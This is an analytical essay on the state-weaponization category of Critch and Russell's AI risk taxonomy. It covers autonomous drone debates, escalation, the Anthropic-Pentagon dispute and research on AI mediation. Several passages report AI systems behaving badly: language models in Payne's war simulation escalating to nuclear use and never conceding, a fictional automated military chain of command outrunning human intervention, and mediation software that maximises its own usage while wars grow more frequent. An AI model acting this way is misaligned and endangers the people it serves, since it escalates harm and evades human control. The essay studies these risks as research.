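# State weaponization in Critch and Russell's taxonomy of societal-scale AI risks

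## The six risk types and what the paper says about states

In June 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, AI researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published "TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI". They sort the risks of large-scale harm from AI into six types by accountability, meaning whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people form a single group, and whether they act deliberately. The sixth type, state weaponization, is harm that a unified group of creators deliberately causes on behalf of a government. Their short description of it mentions war, civil war and law enforcement.

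Critch and Russell use "societal-scale harm" to mean harm to a whole society, or sufficiently widespread harm to individuals and groups. The definition is broad enough to cover both human extinction and the ending of one of their stories, in which a population has slowly become anxious and distrustful about its email.

### Where the paper came from

The paper was part of a public argument that spring about the risk of extinction from AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement on this risk by 30 May 2023. The signatories wanted the world to treat it as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not explain in the statement how AI would cause extinction.

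Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, complained in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"...* that the signatories had offered no tangible scenario. Of the eight broad categories of risk listed on the Center for AI Safety's website, only weaponization seemed to him to have a clear route to extinction. But he questioned what the Center meant by the word, since its main example appeared to be chemical weapons, which international law already bans.

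About a week after the statement, the prominent machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng wrote to readers of his AI newsletter that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction (*Existential Risk?*, 2023). He was asking in earnest, and invited readers to explain the danger or suggest someone who could. He mentioned military AI only in passing. He thought that no nuclear power had publicly considered letting AI launch nuclear weapons by itself, and that regulators who spent time preventing this would have less time for data privacy and antitrust.

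Critch (2023) announced the paper on 13 June in a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, also titled *TASRA*. He described the paper as partly a response to calls for more detailed accounts of how AI could go wrong, such as a recent exchange between Ng and Bengio on Twitter. In the paper, he and Russell cite a video in which Ng and Bengio ask for concrete cases. Critch also hoped the paper would make the case for logically exhaustive arguments as a way of finding risks, an approach he thought people outside the online community LessWrong often do not value.

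Critch and Russell wrote seven numbered stories for readers who doubt the risks and ask how they could happen. They also drew a decision tree, meant to leave no gaps, for readers who worry about having overlooked something. State weaponization is in the tree, but none of the seven stories is about it.

The stories they did write may also not have satisfied Ng. He had asked about extinction, and several of the stories end in far less severe harms, such as unemployment or a decline in trust. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) later remarked in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* that TASRA does not explicitly consider omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. Critch and Russell do, though, name extinction in their conclusion as something AI could cause.

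### Five questions, six types

The decision tree is related to fault tree analysis, a safety engineering technique in which an engineer starts from an unwanted event, such as the unintended launch of a missile, and works backwards through the combinations of faults that could cause it. H. A. Watson developed the technique at Bell Laboratories in the early 1960s for a US Air Force study of the Minuteman nuclear missile's launch controls.

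Critch and Russell also start from an unwanted event, an AI technology that causes societal-scale harm, but they trace it back to people rather than to parts, as an engineer would. Their tree is a chain of five yes-or-no questions about the technology's creators. A "no" determines the risk type, and a "yes" leads to the next question. The questions are paraphrased below.

1. Was there one unified group of creators? If not, the case is Type 1, *diffusion of responsibility*: harm from AI for which no single group is primarily accountable. One of the stories here concerns automated companies that supply one another in a closed loop, which no single company is in a position to stop.
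2. Did the creators expect a large effect on society? If not, it is Type 2, *bigger than expected*. In one story a company generates artificial hate speech in order to train a filter, the collection leaks, and people who want to incite hatred start borrowing from it.
3. Did they expect the effect to be harmful? If not, it is Type 3, *worse than expected*. An email assistant learns that nervous users accept more of its suggestions, and over some years it makes a large part of the population nervous.
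4. Did they intend the harm? If not, it is Type 4, *willful indifference*: the creators foresee the harm and allow it as a side effect of another goal, typically profit.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, *criminal weaponization*. If they were, it is Type 6, *state weaponization*.

A case is Type 6 only if the answer to all five questions is yes: one group made the technology, expected it to have a large effect, expected that effect to be harmful, wanted the harm, and was working for a government. This makes the type narrower than its name might suggest. If a government's system does enormous damage by mistake, the case falls under another type at the second or third question, before the question about governments comes up. An outbreak of war is not enough either. In the Corrupt Mediator story, wars between states become more frequent, but the cause is a badly designed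 negotiating tool whose maker meant no harm, and Critch and Russell put the story under Type 3.

The questions are also all about the creators, not the aims of the AI system. A system that set out to kill people for reasons of its own would have no type of its own, and would be classified by what its makers had expected and wanted. In their later tree, Critch and Tsimerman ask first whether anyone intended to kill, and then whether the intention lay with states, institutions, individuals or the AI. They describe TASRA as a taxonomy based on the presence or absence of an intent to cause harm. That describes the fourth question well but the whole taxonomy only loosely, since the first question is about the creators' unity, the next two are about their expectations and the last is about whom they serve.

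### Why accountability

If the questions have definite answers, every case falls into exactly one of the six types, because each of the five questions has two answers and each answer leads either to a type or to another question. But it is easy to make a taxonomy exhaustive without making it useful. For example, dividing AI harms into those that begin north of the equator and those that don't would cover every case but help nobody. Critch and Russell acknowledge that many exhaustive taxonomies are possible and that only some are useful. They single out two signs that a taxonomy is useful, which are that it reveals new risks or that it reveals practical approaches to safety.

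Sorting by accountability seems to pass that test for most of the types, because the remedy depends on who would have to change. Under diffusion of responsibility there is nobody in particular to correct, so Critch and Russell call for institutions that can monitor how algorithms interact across the world economy. For developers who misjudge the reach of their product, they propose professional standards and AI systems that can predict and limit their own impact. Better tools will do little to sway developers who know about the harm and do not care, so for them Critch and Russell propose industry norms, outside audits, and AI systems whose workings an auditor can follow.

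State weaponization fits this pattern badly. Many of the remedies for the other types depend on a government to pass regulation, back audits or arrest criminals. When the accountable party is itself a government, identifying it still leaves the problem of finding someone who can restrain it. This may partly explain why the pages on Type 6 devote much more space to giving states fewer reasons to fight than to holding them to account.

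### The Type 6 section as it stands

Critch and Russell give state weaponization eleven paragraphs. They begin with the defence they proposed against criminals, which is to release software in a form that nobody can take apart. Their example is a program that describes pictures in words. The developer adds a check that rejects any picture with a person in it, then scrambles the code with a cryptographic method called indistinguishability obfuscation, so that a hacker cannot remove the check and keep the rest. The method was too inefficient for practical use when they wrote, but they suggest that similar tools could also hinder states without strong AI laboratories. A state that can build such a program itself has no need to break into someone else's, and Critch and Russell turn next to these more capable states.

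The war sketch that follows is a single paragraph of five sentences that moves from drone battles without casualties to mass killing. Critch and Russell then ask whether computer scientists can do anything more positive than refuse to help design lethal autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. They think AI might reduce states' incentives to go to war, although they call this a long shot and expect any given attempt to fail.

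The remaining seven paragraphs propose two lines of research. The first is on mediation tools, AI systems that help parties understand each other and propose terms both accept. The second is on methods by which several parties could share control of a powerful AI system. Critch and Russell develop both in some detail, including a formal model of a game in which an AI assistant helps one player explain a goal to another. The danger itself gets only one paragraph and is thinly described, though that allocation may well be right for computer scientists looking for a problem to work on.

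Critch and Russell's short description of the type lists law enforcement as one of three settings, but law enforcement appears only there, in the figure that sets out the taxonomy. The eleven paragraphs do not discuss police, civil war or surveillance. They mention oppression once, as something that befalls populations after mass killings have already targeted them. A government that used AI to oppress its citizens without first massacring them is therefore missing from the discussion, though presumably not from the type. The paper comes closest to the subject in its section on criminals, where the check on the picture-describer is meant to stop members of the public from using it to target or study individuals.

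Others were raising these topics at the time. The Center for AI Safety's list, as Cristianini reported it in Freethink, included both weaponization and the facilitation of oppressive regimes. In his letter, Ng shared the linguist Emily Bender's list of the real harms of AI, which had surveillance as its second item.

State weaponization has no numbered story, only a sketch of war. In Story 4, by contrast, a firm called X-corp uses an automated system to test different settings for attracting users. The tests show that the user base grows when users create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees object, and one of them brings in an outside auditor. But the auditor cannot understand the system, no regulation requires X-corp to make it intelligible, and the company carries on as before. A sceptical reader can dispute any of these steps, and can also see where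 a rule about intelligibility might have changed the outcome. The war sketch gives the reader much less to dispute because it has no invented country, no decision and no failed attempt to stop.

Critch and Russell say they give no story for criminal weaponization because it is not difficult to imagine AI causing trouble in the wrong hands. They don't explain why Type 6 has no story. Perhaps they thought the same reason applied, and Cristianini's remark that weaponization was the one category with a clear route to extinction lends some support to that view. But he asked for clarification of that route too. A reader may accept that armies will use AI to kill people and still not see how a war with AI becomes a catastrophe on a different scale from a war without it.

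The difference also shows in how Critch advertised the paper. His highlights included the "production web" story and two "bigger than expected" stories, and he named the email helper, the corrupt mediator and the A/B testing case. He covered criminals and states together in a single line, using the word "concerns".

In their later taxonomy, published in 2025, Critch and Tsimerman put states first among those who might intend to kill. They illustrate the category with a three-stage account of a conflict between states that leaves almost nobody alive.

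## From drone battles to mass killing

The war sketch is short enough to set out as an argument. Critch and Russell make four claims in it:

1. Drones could fight one another in place of soldiers, so that nations could find out who would win a war without anyone dying.
2. Drones that can do this are technically not far from drones that could kill people en masse.
3. Conflicts of this kind could escalate.
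4. The result could be unprecedented violence and death, with fear and oppression among the populations that the killers had targeted.

Most of the scenario concerns what could happen, and few readers will deny that a drone war could escalate. A sceptic like Ng would also want to know why each stage would lead to the next. Critch and Russell do not explain this, and they cite no sources in the paragraph.

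### Why the loser would not give up

Critch and Russell attribute the idea of casualty-free battles to unnamed others. They say only that such battles would be a major improvement on current warfare if the conflict went no further. They do not explain why a state whose drones had lost would accept the result.

Russell had already rejected the idea that robot armies could settle wars. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology the year before the taxonomy, he wrote that if they could, so could a game of tiddlywinks. In his view, wars end when one or both sides can no longer bear the death and destruction.

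Paul Scharre agrees with him on this, though the two have publicly disagreed about much else. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people will probably have to suffer and die for wars to end, whatever the machines do. He also expects armies to keep some soldiers near the front, because short-range radio links to robots are easier to protect than long-range ones. He cites the Gatling gun as a cautionary example. Its inventor hoped that a faster-firing weapon would mean fewer soldiers on the battlefield, but its descendants, the machine guns of the First World War, had the opposite effect.

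A casualty-free battle between machines might still persuade one side to give way if it showed that the other was far stronger, and Scharre grants that weaker countries generally do give way when the gap is large. But he also points to Ukraine, where he and many other analysts expected Russia to win in thirty days. Counts of tanks and aircraft had not measured morale, leadership or the will to fight. A battle between drones wouldn't measure them either, so a government that thought its people could endure more than the enemy's would have a reason to keep fighting after losing its machines.

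The first claim is therefore weak, but its weakness helps the rest of the argument, because if destroying drones does not make an enemy give in, the winner of the drone battle still has to hurt or threaten people to end the war. This gives the winner a motive for moving on to human targets, which is missing from the sketch otherwise.

### "Slaughterbots" and its critics

Critch and Russell give no date or mechanism for the second claim, about how close the technology is. They also don't use the word "autonomous" until the next paragraph, although autonomy is what would make killing on this scale practical. An army needs about ten thousand pilots to fly ten thousand remotely controlled drones at once, but if the drones choose their own targets, one person can launch as many as the army can buy. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell compared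 this to Google, which serves a billion users without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps.

Russell had made a version of this argument to diplomats at UN talks in Geneva in 2015. He reasoned that a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill at close range with three grams of explosive, and speculated that one shipping container might hold a million of these drones. A Swiss government drone centre later tested a three-gram shaped charge, an explosive that concentrates its force in one direction, on a model of a head. The centre concluded that a victim would have very little chance of surviving.

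Russell's talks went badly, so he tried a film. *Slaughterbots* (2017) is just under eight minutes long and was funded by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. In it, the head of an arms company shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies up to it and fires a charge into the skull. He promises that a buyer could kill half a city for $25 million. Drones later attack members of the US Congress and students in several countries.

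Viewers never learn who is behind the attacks. Russell calls the atrocities "unattributed", and The Drive's *Slaughterbots Short Film Warns of the Dangers of Weaponized Drones* describes an unknown party that gains control of the weapons after a security breach. Scharre took the attackers to be terrorists. A government could be responsible, but the film gives no more reason to suspect one than anyone else. It leaves open who is accountable, so it cannot serve as the missing story for state weaponization.

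Scharre published his objections a month after the premiere, in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He accepted that people could build such drones. What he disputed were four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reproduces:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
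- Terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

He thought these ranged from questionable to fanciful. The US government was already working on ways to jam, shoot down and catch small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also doubted that a treaty would help, since anyone can turn a hobby drone into a crude weapon.

Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. They argued that autonomous weapons could plausibly become weapons of mass destruction whose use an attacker could scale up at will, and that the record of earlier bans contradicted Scharre's pessimism about treaties. Scharre replied again in a passage posted by CNAS (2018), writing that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will come of it, and that these disagreements are as much about politics and institutions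 as about engineering.

Only Scharre's first two assumptions, about mass production and defence, matter for the war sketch. The other two, about whether terrorists could obtain the drones and coordinate an attack, are irrelevant if a state does the killing.

The evidence on defence is mixed. In 2017 Russell knew of no effective countermeasure to a large swarm. The US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, and a defensive swarm would have to be waiting wherever an attack might come. According to CNAS (2025), skilled American crews with sophisticated air defences have since defeated most of the drone attacks that began in October 2023, though each attack involved only one or two drones or missiles. This supports Scharre on bases and warships, but it is much weaker evidence about cities, where few people have an air defence crew nearby and people cannot stay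 indoors indefinitely.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) concluded that production capacity and cost make autonomous weapons unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term. They count an event as a global catastrophe only if it kills at least a million people, in several regions of the world, within a few years at most. A state could kill half a million people in one country without meeting that definition, and Critch and Russell would rightly still call that societal-scale harm. But Critch and Russell also used the word "unprecedented". The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, and drones alone seem unlikely to surpass that soon.

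### Pilots in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers some evidence on the first two claims. Both sides use enormous numbers of drones, but people are still dying. Scharre describes the conflict as a war of attrition over who will bear more suffering for longer. Drones seem to have made the front line more static, because each side can see the other gathering troops for an assault.

Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons. Scharre says people control most of them remotely and the drones do not really cooperate with one another. Lawfare describes Ukrainian soldiers steering small attack drones from miles away, using virtual reality glasses or computer screens. Workers assemble the drones from commercial and 3D-printed parts in hundreds of ordinary office buildings. The hardware for cheap flying weapons is therefore plentiful, but a person still picks the target in most cases.

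Russell cites Libya in 2020 as an example of an autonomous attack on people. According to a 2021 UN report, Turkish-made Kargu drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters. Russell interprets this as autonomous targeting, although the word "remotely" leaves some doubt about how much the drones did without human control. The targets were combatants, and the attack was nowhere near the scale of a massacre.

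Critch and Russell are probably right that the technical distance is short. Russell told Crowder that a wartime crash programme could produce something like the film's drones in under two years. But Scharre thinks the biggest barrier is adoption by militaries, which have to buy the systems, learn to use them and sometimes give up cherished ways of fighting. He expects isolated uses of autonomous weapons within five to ten years and battles too fast for human control in perhaps thirty or forty. The later date depends heavily on how armies behave in peacetime. He also says that what works on the battlefield will ultimately determine what militaries adopt, and a large war could speed up adoption considerably.

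### How a conflict might escalate

Critch and Russell do not say who escalates or why. Elsewhere, Russell and Scharre have offered quite different explanations.

Russell argues in his *Issues in Science and Technology* article that a conflict fought with swarms of small weapons can grow from ten casualties to a thousand and then to a hundred thousand without crossing a clear threshold. A government could approve each increase because it was only a little worse than the last. Using a nuclear weapon, by contrast, is an unmistakable step, and leaders know when they are about to take it.

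Scharre is more worried about speed. He fears a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crashes in which trading algorithms drive prices down before anybody can react. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading, but war has no equivalent. An army that distrusts its automated systems may still feel obliged to use them if the enemy's are faster. Critch and Russell describe the 2010 flash crash, which took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, but they use it to illustrate diffusion of responsibility and do not apply it to war. Scharre acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Missiles and armies take time to move, so outside cyberspace even a highly automated exchange would probably last hours, and an invasion days or weeks.

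Nobody has observed a war between automated militaries, but researchers have simulated one with AI systems. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the large language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21. Both sides moved simultaneously. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

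In 95 per cent of the games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and posturing and does not require anyone to fire a weapon. But Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum.

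The models had eight options for making concessions, from a minimal one to surrender, but none ever chose any of them, even when losing. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. If real systems behaved like this, a state that relied on them might find it hard to accept defeat in a drone battle.

Payne's simulations lack the stakes of a real war, since nobody dies and the models have no country to lose. He invented the scenarios and built deadlines into particular ones, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the plot. The sample was also small, at 21 games. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning. He cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than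 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The results may therefore be better evidence about these models than about how wars unfold. They would matter for a real war mainly if a government let such a system make decisions or came to depend on its advice.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), published in the same month as the taxonomy, includes a story about how a government might come to do that. In "Automated Warfare", military officials start by asking AI systems to work out the most promising plans. The systems prove reliably better than people, so the officials give them more influence. Military leaders know that a malfunction could set off a war and would prefer every country to automate less, but they do not trust their adversaries to hold back. Eventually most of the chain of command is automated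 on all sides. Then one system falsely detects an attack. Automated strikes and counter-strikes follow faster than in any earlier conflict, and the people trying to respond cannot find the source of the problem because the systems are opaque.

This story is fictional and its countries are unnamed, but it has decision-makers with understandable reasons, a trigger, and an explanation of why nobody stops the war in time. The war sketch lacks these elements, and a reader can check some of them against history. For instance, there was a real false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for launches and reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction, partly because he did not trust the new system and partly because a first strike with only five missiles made no sense. Scharre uses the incident to show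 how human judgment can help in such a decision, and the plot of "Automated Warfare" depends on nobody intervening as Petrov did.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) criticises recent taxonomies of AI risk, including the fuller account by Hendrycks and colleagues, for showing that catastrophe is conceivable without offering practical guidance. This criticism applies more strongly to Critch and Russell's five-sentence sketch.

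Critch and Russell also leave nuclear weapons out of the sketch. Maas and colleagues judge that AI used in, around or against nuclear arsenals has a much higher potential for global catastrophe than autonomous weapons do, and they outline six hypothetical ways it could make nuclear escalation more likely. If a drone war between nuclear powers ended in unprecedented death, nuclear weapons would probably cause most of the deaths. Unlike the sketch, both "Automated Warfare" and the nuclear route can lead to disaster without anyone wanting to kill a population, so it is doubtful that they belong under state weaponization.

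### Who would be killed, and why

By the end of the sketch, a state has carried out mass killings, but Critch and Russell do not say which state or why. Escalation between two armies does not fully explain the killings, since a state can win a war without deliberately massacring civilians.

Russell's *Issues in Science and Technology* article suggests a reason. He writes that a swarm could be programmed to kill all the males between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic or religious group. Unlike a nuclear weapon, it would leave the buildings standing and create no radioactive crater. This might attract a government that wanted land without its inhabitants or wanted to eliminate a minority. The government would not need to fight a drone battle first or let a conflict escalate. On this account, the second claim leads directly to the fourth, and the other two are unnecessary.

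At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the American and British delegations argued that automated target identification could reduce the risk to civilians. Russell replies that this holds only if armies use the weapons no more often than they now use remotely piloted drones, in settings that are no less clear, and against the same kinds of targets. A system accurate enough to spare civilians could also be used to target them. When Human Rights Watch asked for Russell's support in 2013, it raised the concern that robots lack the compassion that can restrain soldiers from killing civilians. A state planning a massacre has usually needed many people willing to carry it out, but with autonomous weapons it might need very few.

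The victims in *Slaughterbots* include student activists whom the attackers single out. A government that could do the same to a few hundred of its critics might frighten many more into silence, with far fewer deaths than in the war sketch.

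## Refusal, mediation and shared control as remedies

A government that wants such weapons needs software and people able to write it. A developer can withhold usable software by locking a program against harmful uses, or withhold labor by refusing to write the program. These are the two responses that Critch and Russell discuss most briefly.

### Locks

Critch and Russell prefer their lock, an obfuscated check on inputs, to leaving the forbidden examples out of the training data. An image-captioning model that never saw a person in training may still describe people quite well by generalizing from other images.

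Even perfect obfuscation would only protect the check, and for some programs it is hard to think of a check that would work. A program can check whether a picture contains a person. But Critch and Russell also mention delivery drone software, which somebody could reuse to carry explosives. The flight is much the same whether the drone carries a parcel or a bomb, so the software may have nothing to check.

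A developer must also want to build a lock, and a laboratory that works for its own government has little reason to lock that government out.

### Anthropic's refusal

Critch and Russell mention refusal in a single sentence and do not ask whether it would work. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, offers a partial test.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not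 yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military contractors, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

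Anthropic was willing to work for the military, and its terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The two limits existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce them technologically or see directly how the Pentagon was using the model. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, but would accept no limits beyond those in US law. It is therefore hard to identify any weapon that Anthropic's refusal prevented.

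The Pentagon found other suppliers within nine weeks of Trump's order. In mid-February Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). On 1 May DefenseScoop (2026) reported that eight companies had agreed to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". OpenAI and Google were among them, even though some of their employees had filed a brief in support of Anthropic in March. Refusal by one company may cause some delay, but it is unlikely to do much more unless its competitors refuse too.

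The courts have been considering whether the government could punish Anthropic, not whether the government had to accept the company's terms. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Judge Rita Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that the military faces operational uncertainty when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That would be a serious worry if Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during an operation, but the court found it undisputed that the company has no backdoor access once the model is deployed in a national security system.

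The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government on 25 September in a separate case about a designation under a different law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it. The panel split two to one, and the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

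Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not stop the Pentagon from buying elsewhere, but it would make refusal cheaper for the next company. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars because of the designation, and few companies would accept that loss for a principle.

A treaty could bind competing suppliers at the same time by binding their governments. But Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. They settled for a mandate to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding.

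### The game of Alice, Bob and Medi

Mediation might give states fewer reasons to use such weapons, even if they cannot be kept from having them. Critch and Russell's research problem for mediation is a video game with two human players and an AI assistant called Medi. Alice can see the goal of the game but has no controller. Bob, on the other side of the world, has the screen and the controller but does not know the goal. Alice can write Bob a message or choose one that Medi suggests. The team's score is Bob's score in the game minus a penalty for the messages Alice writes herself, which represents the trouble of writing an email.

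Suppose Alice could write a message that would lead Bob to score 10, but writing it would deduct 3 points, leaving the team with 7. If one of Medi's suggestions, which carry no deduction, would lead Bob to score 8, Alice should send that instead, even though it is the worse message. If writing deducted only 1 point, she should write her own, since the team would end up with 9. Medi's early suggestions will be much worse than Alice's messages, and the research question is whether practice with many different players and games can make Medi's suggestions worth sending.

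Formally, the game is a *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, a model in which several agents act over a series of steps and share one score. Each agent has its own possible actions and its own observations, which reveal only part of the situation. The next situation depends on the current one and on what all the agents do, with some randomness. In this game, Alice chooses and writes messages, Bob makes moves in the video game, and Medi displays lists of suggestions.

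The game is quite unlike diplomacy because Alice and Bob share a score. Alice wants Bob to understand her, and Bob has no goal that conflicts with hers. Two governments arguing over a border have conflicting goals, and either may gain by exaggerating what it is prepared to fight for, so a tool that helps a government explain itself could also help it bluff.

Critch and Russell propose a more realistic version as the next step. Alice and Bob would each have a goal, each could affect the other's, and Medi would suggest messages to both. It could also send them the same message, which would become a contract if both agreed to it. But Critch and Russell do not explain how to score Medi. If its score were the sum of the two players' scores, Medi could do well by arranging a deal that ruined Bob, as long as Alice gained more than he lost. If its score were the number of contracts, Medi could raise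 it by getting the players to agree to almost any contract.

Mediation also works only if both parties would prefer a deal, so it can do little for a minority whose own government wants to eliminate them.

### Sharing control of a machine

Two states that want a deal may still disagree about what will happen after they sign it. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) works out what this disagreement means for a machine that acts for both of them, its *principals*. A policy for the machine is *Pareto-optimal*, or efficient, if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, with each principal judging by its own beliefs.

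An older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that when principals agree about the probabilities, an efficient machine gives each principal's interests a fixed weight and maximises the weighted total. Critch and Russell proved that this no longer works in general when the principals' beliefs differ. The machine should then estimate how good an action is for each principal using that principal's own beliefs. It should also multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that the principal had assigned to what the machine has since observed, so influence shifts towards whoever predicted events better.

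For example, suppose Alice and Bob share a machine that controls a resource worth 100. They agree that Alice will get all of it if a certain signal appears, and Bob will get all of it otherwise. Alice thinks the signal has a probability of 0.9, and Bob thinks 0.1. Each therefore expects to get 90, although the whole resource is worth only 100. Both prefer this deal to an even split, which would give them 50 each.

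If their starting weights are equal, the ratio after the signal is 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1, and the machine gives the resource to Alice. If they disagreed just as strongly about a second, independent signal and Alice were right again, the ratio would become 81 to 1.

The 2017 paper uses a bet on the colour of a cake to show why fixed weights fail. Alice and Bob each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. If the machine gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 27. A machine with fixed weights cannot achieve this. If Alice has more than two-thirds of the weight, she gets the cake whatever its colour, and if she has less than a third, Bob does. If her weight is between those values, they get half each, which is worth only 20.

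But Alice and Bob cannot both be right. If Alice's probability for the signal is correct, Bob's true expectation from the resource deal is 10 rather than 90, and the even split would have been much better for him. Critch and Russell return to this problem in the taxonomy, describing a tension between treating both parties fairly and getting them to agree. A mediator that noticed Bob's mistake could secure his agreement by keeping quiet, but if it proposed only terms that were fair to him, he might think them poor and walk away.

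They see no way to eliminate the trade-off except by eliminating the difference in beliefs. If Medi could convince Bob that the signal was likely, Bob would turn down the bet. He and Alice would then have to divide the 100 without the illusion that they could each have 90, which might well be harder.

Applying this approach to states raises further problems. Critch and Russell note that it could make negotiations more successful only if the principals remain willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled. A state whose weight had fallen to a tenth would still have its army, and the theorem gives it no reason to uphold the contract. They also leave for later work the case where principals keep some active control over the machine, as governments surely would.

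The theorem does not determine the starting weights either. A policy that starts by favouring Alice nine to one can be just as efficient as one that starts with equal weights. Rival governments would presumably argue most about these starting weights.

Critch's main motivation for the 2017 paper was to prevent an arms race. If two nations cannot agree on what a jointly owned AI system should do, each may rush to build its own, leaving less time to make it safe. A system that both nations wanted to share would remove one reason for such a race, though it would do much less to prevent a war over territory.

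### The Corrupt Mediator

Critch and Russell's own Story 3b is an obvious objection to mediation tools, but they don't mention it when they propose such tools. In it, the company Mediation.AI releases software to help large institutions with negotiations that involve overwhelming amounts of communication. Many neighbouring governments start using it to negotiate laws and treaties. The software learns to increase how much people use it, and the company treats the increased use as a sign that the software is working well.

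The mediation software keeps resolving short-term disputes, which relieves the officials involved, but the agreements between their governments become more and more complex. The governments come to depend on the software for foreign affairs. Trade relations slowly decline, and no single country can negotiate its way out. Wars gradually become more frequent because countries have less incentive to cooperate.

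Medi has a better objective than this software, since it does well only if Bob does well in the game. But the scoring rule penalizes Alice for writing messages and not for relying on Medi, so she will probably write less as Medi improves. This is harmless in a video game, but a foreign ministry that came to rely on a mediator like Medi might end up with nobody who could negotiate a treaty unaided. A game also produces a score quickly, whereas it may take decades to learn whether a treaty has kept the peace. The developer of a real mediation tool would be tempted to measure something quicker, such as usage or the number of agreements signed.

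After the story, Critch and Russell discuss a partial remedy called an *assistance game*. The AI system tries to serve a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are, and learns about them from the person's behaviour. Deceiving the person would be a poor strategy, because it would distort the system's information about what the person wants. They caution that such a system can still malfunction if its designers specify the game wrongly. The basic version also involves only one person, while a mediator has to serve parties whose preferences conflict.

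A good mediator would differ from the corrupt one in ways that governments could check. Its developers would judge it by what happened after the parties signed, including whether the parties kept to the terms and whether the dispute returned. Officials could explain an agreement without the software's help. A government could stop using the tool and still manage its existing agreements, which the countries in the story apparently cannot do. The mediator would also warn both parties when a proposal appealed to them only because they were making opposite predictions.

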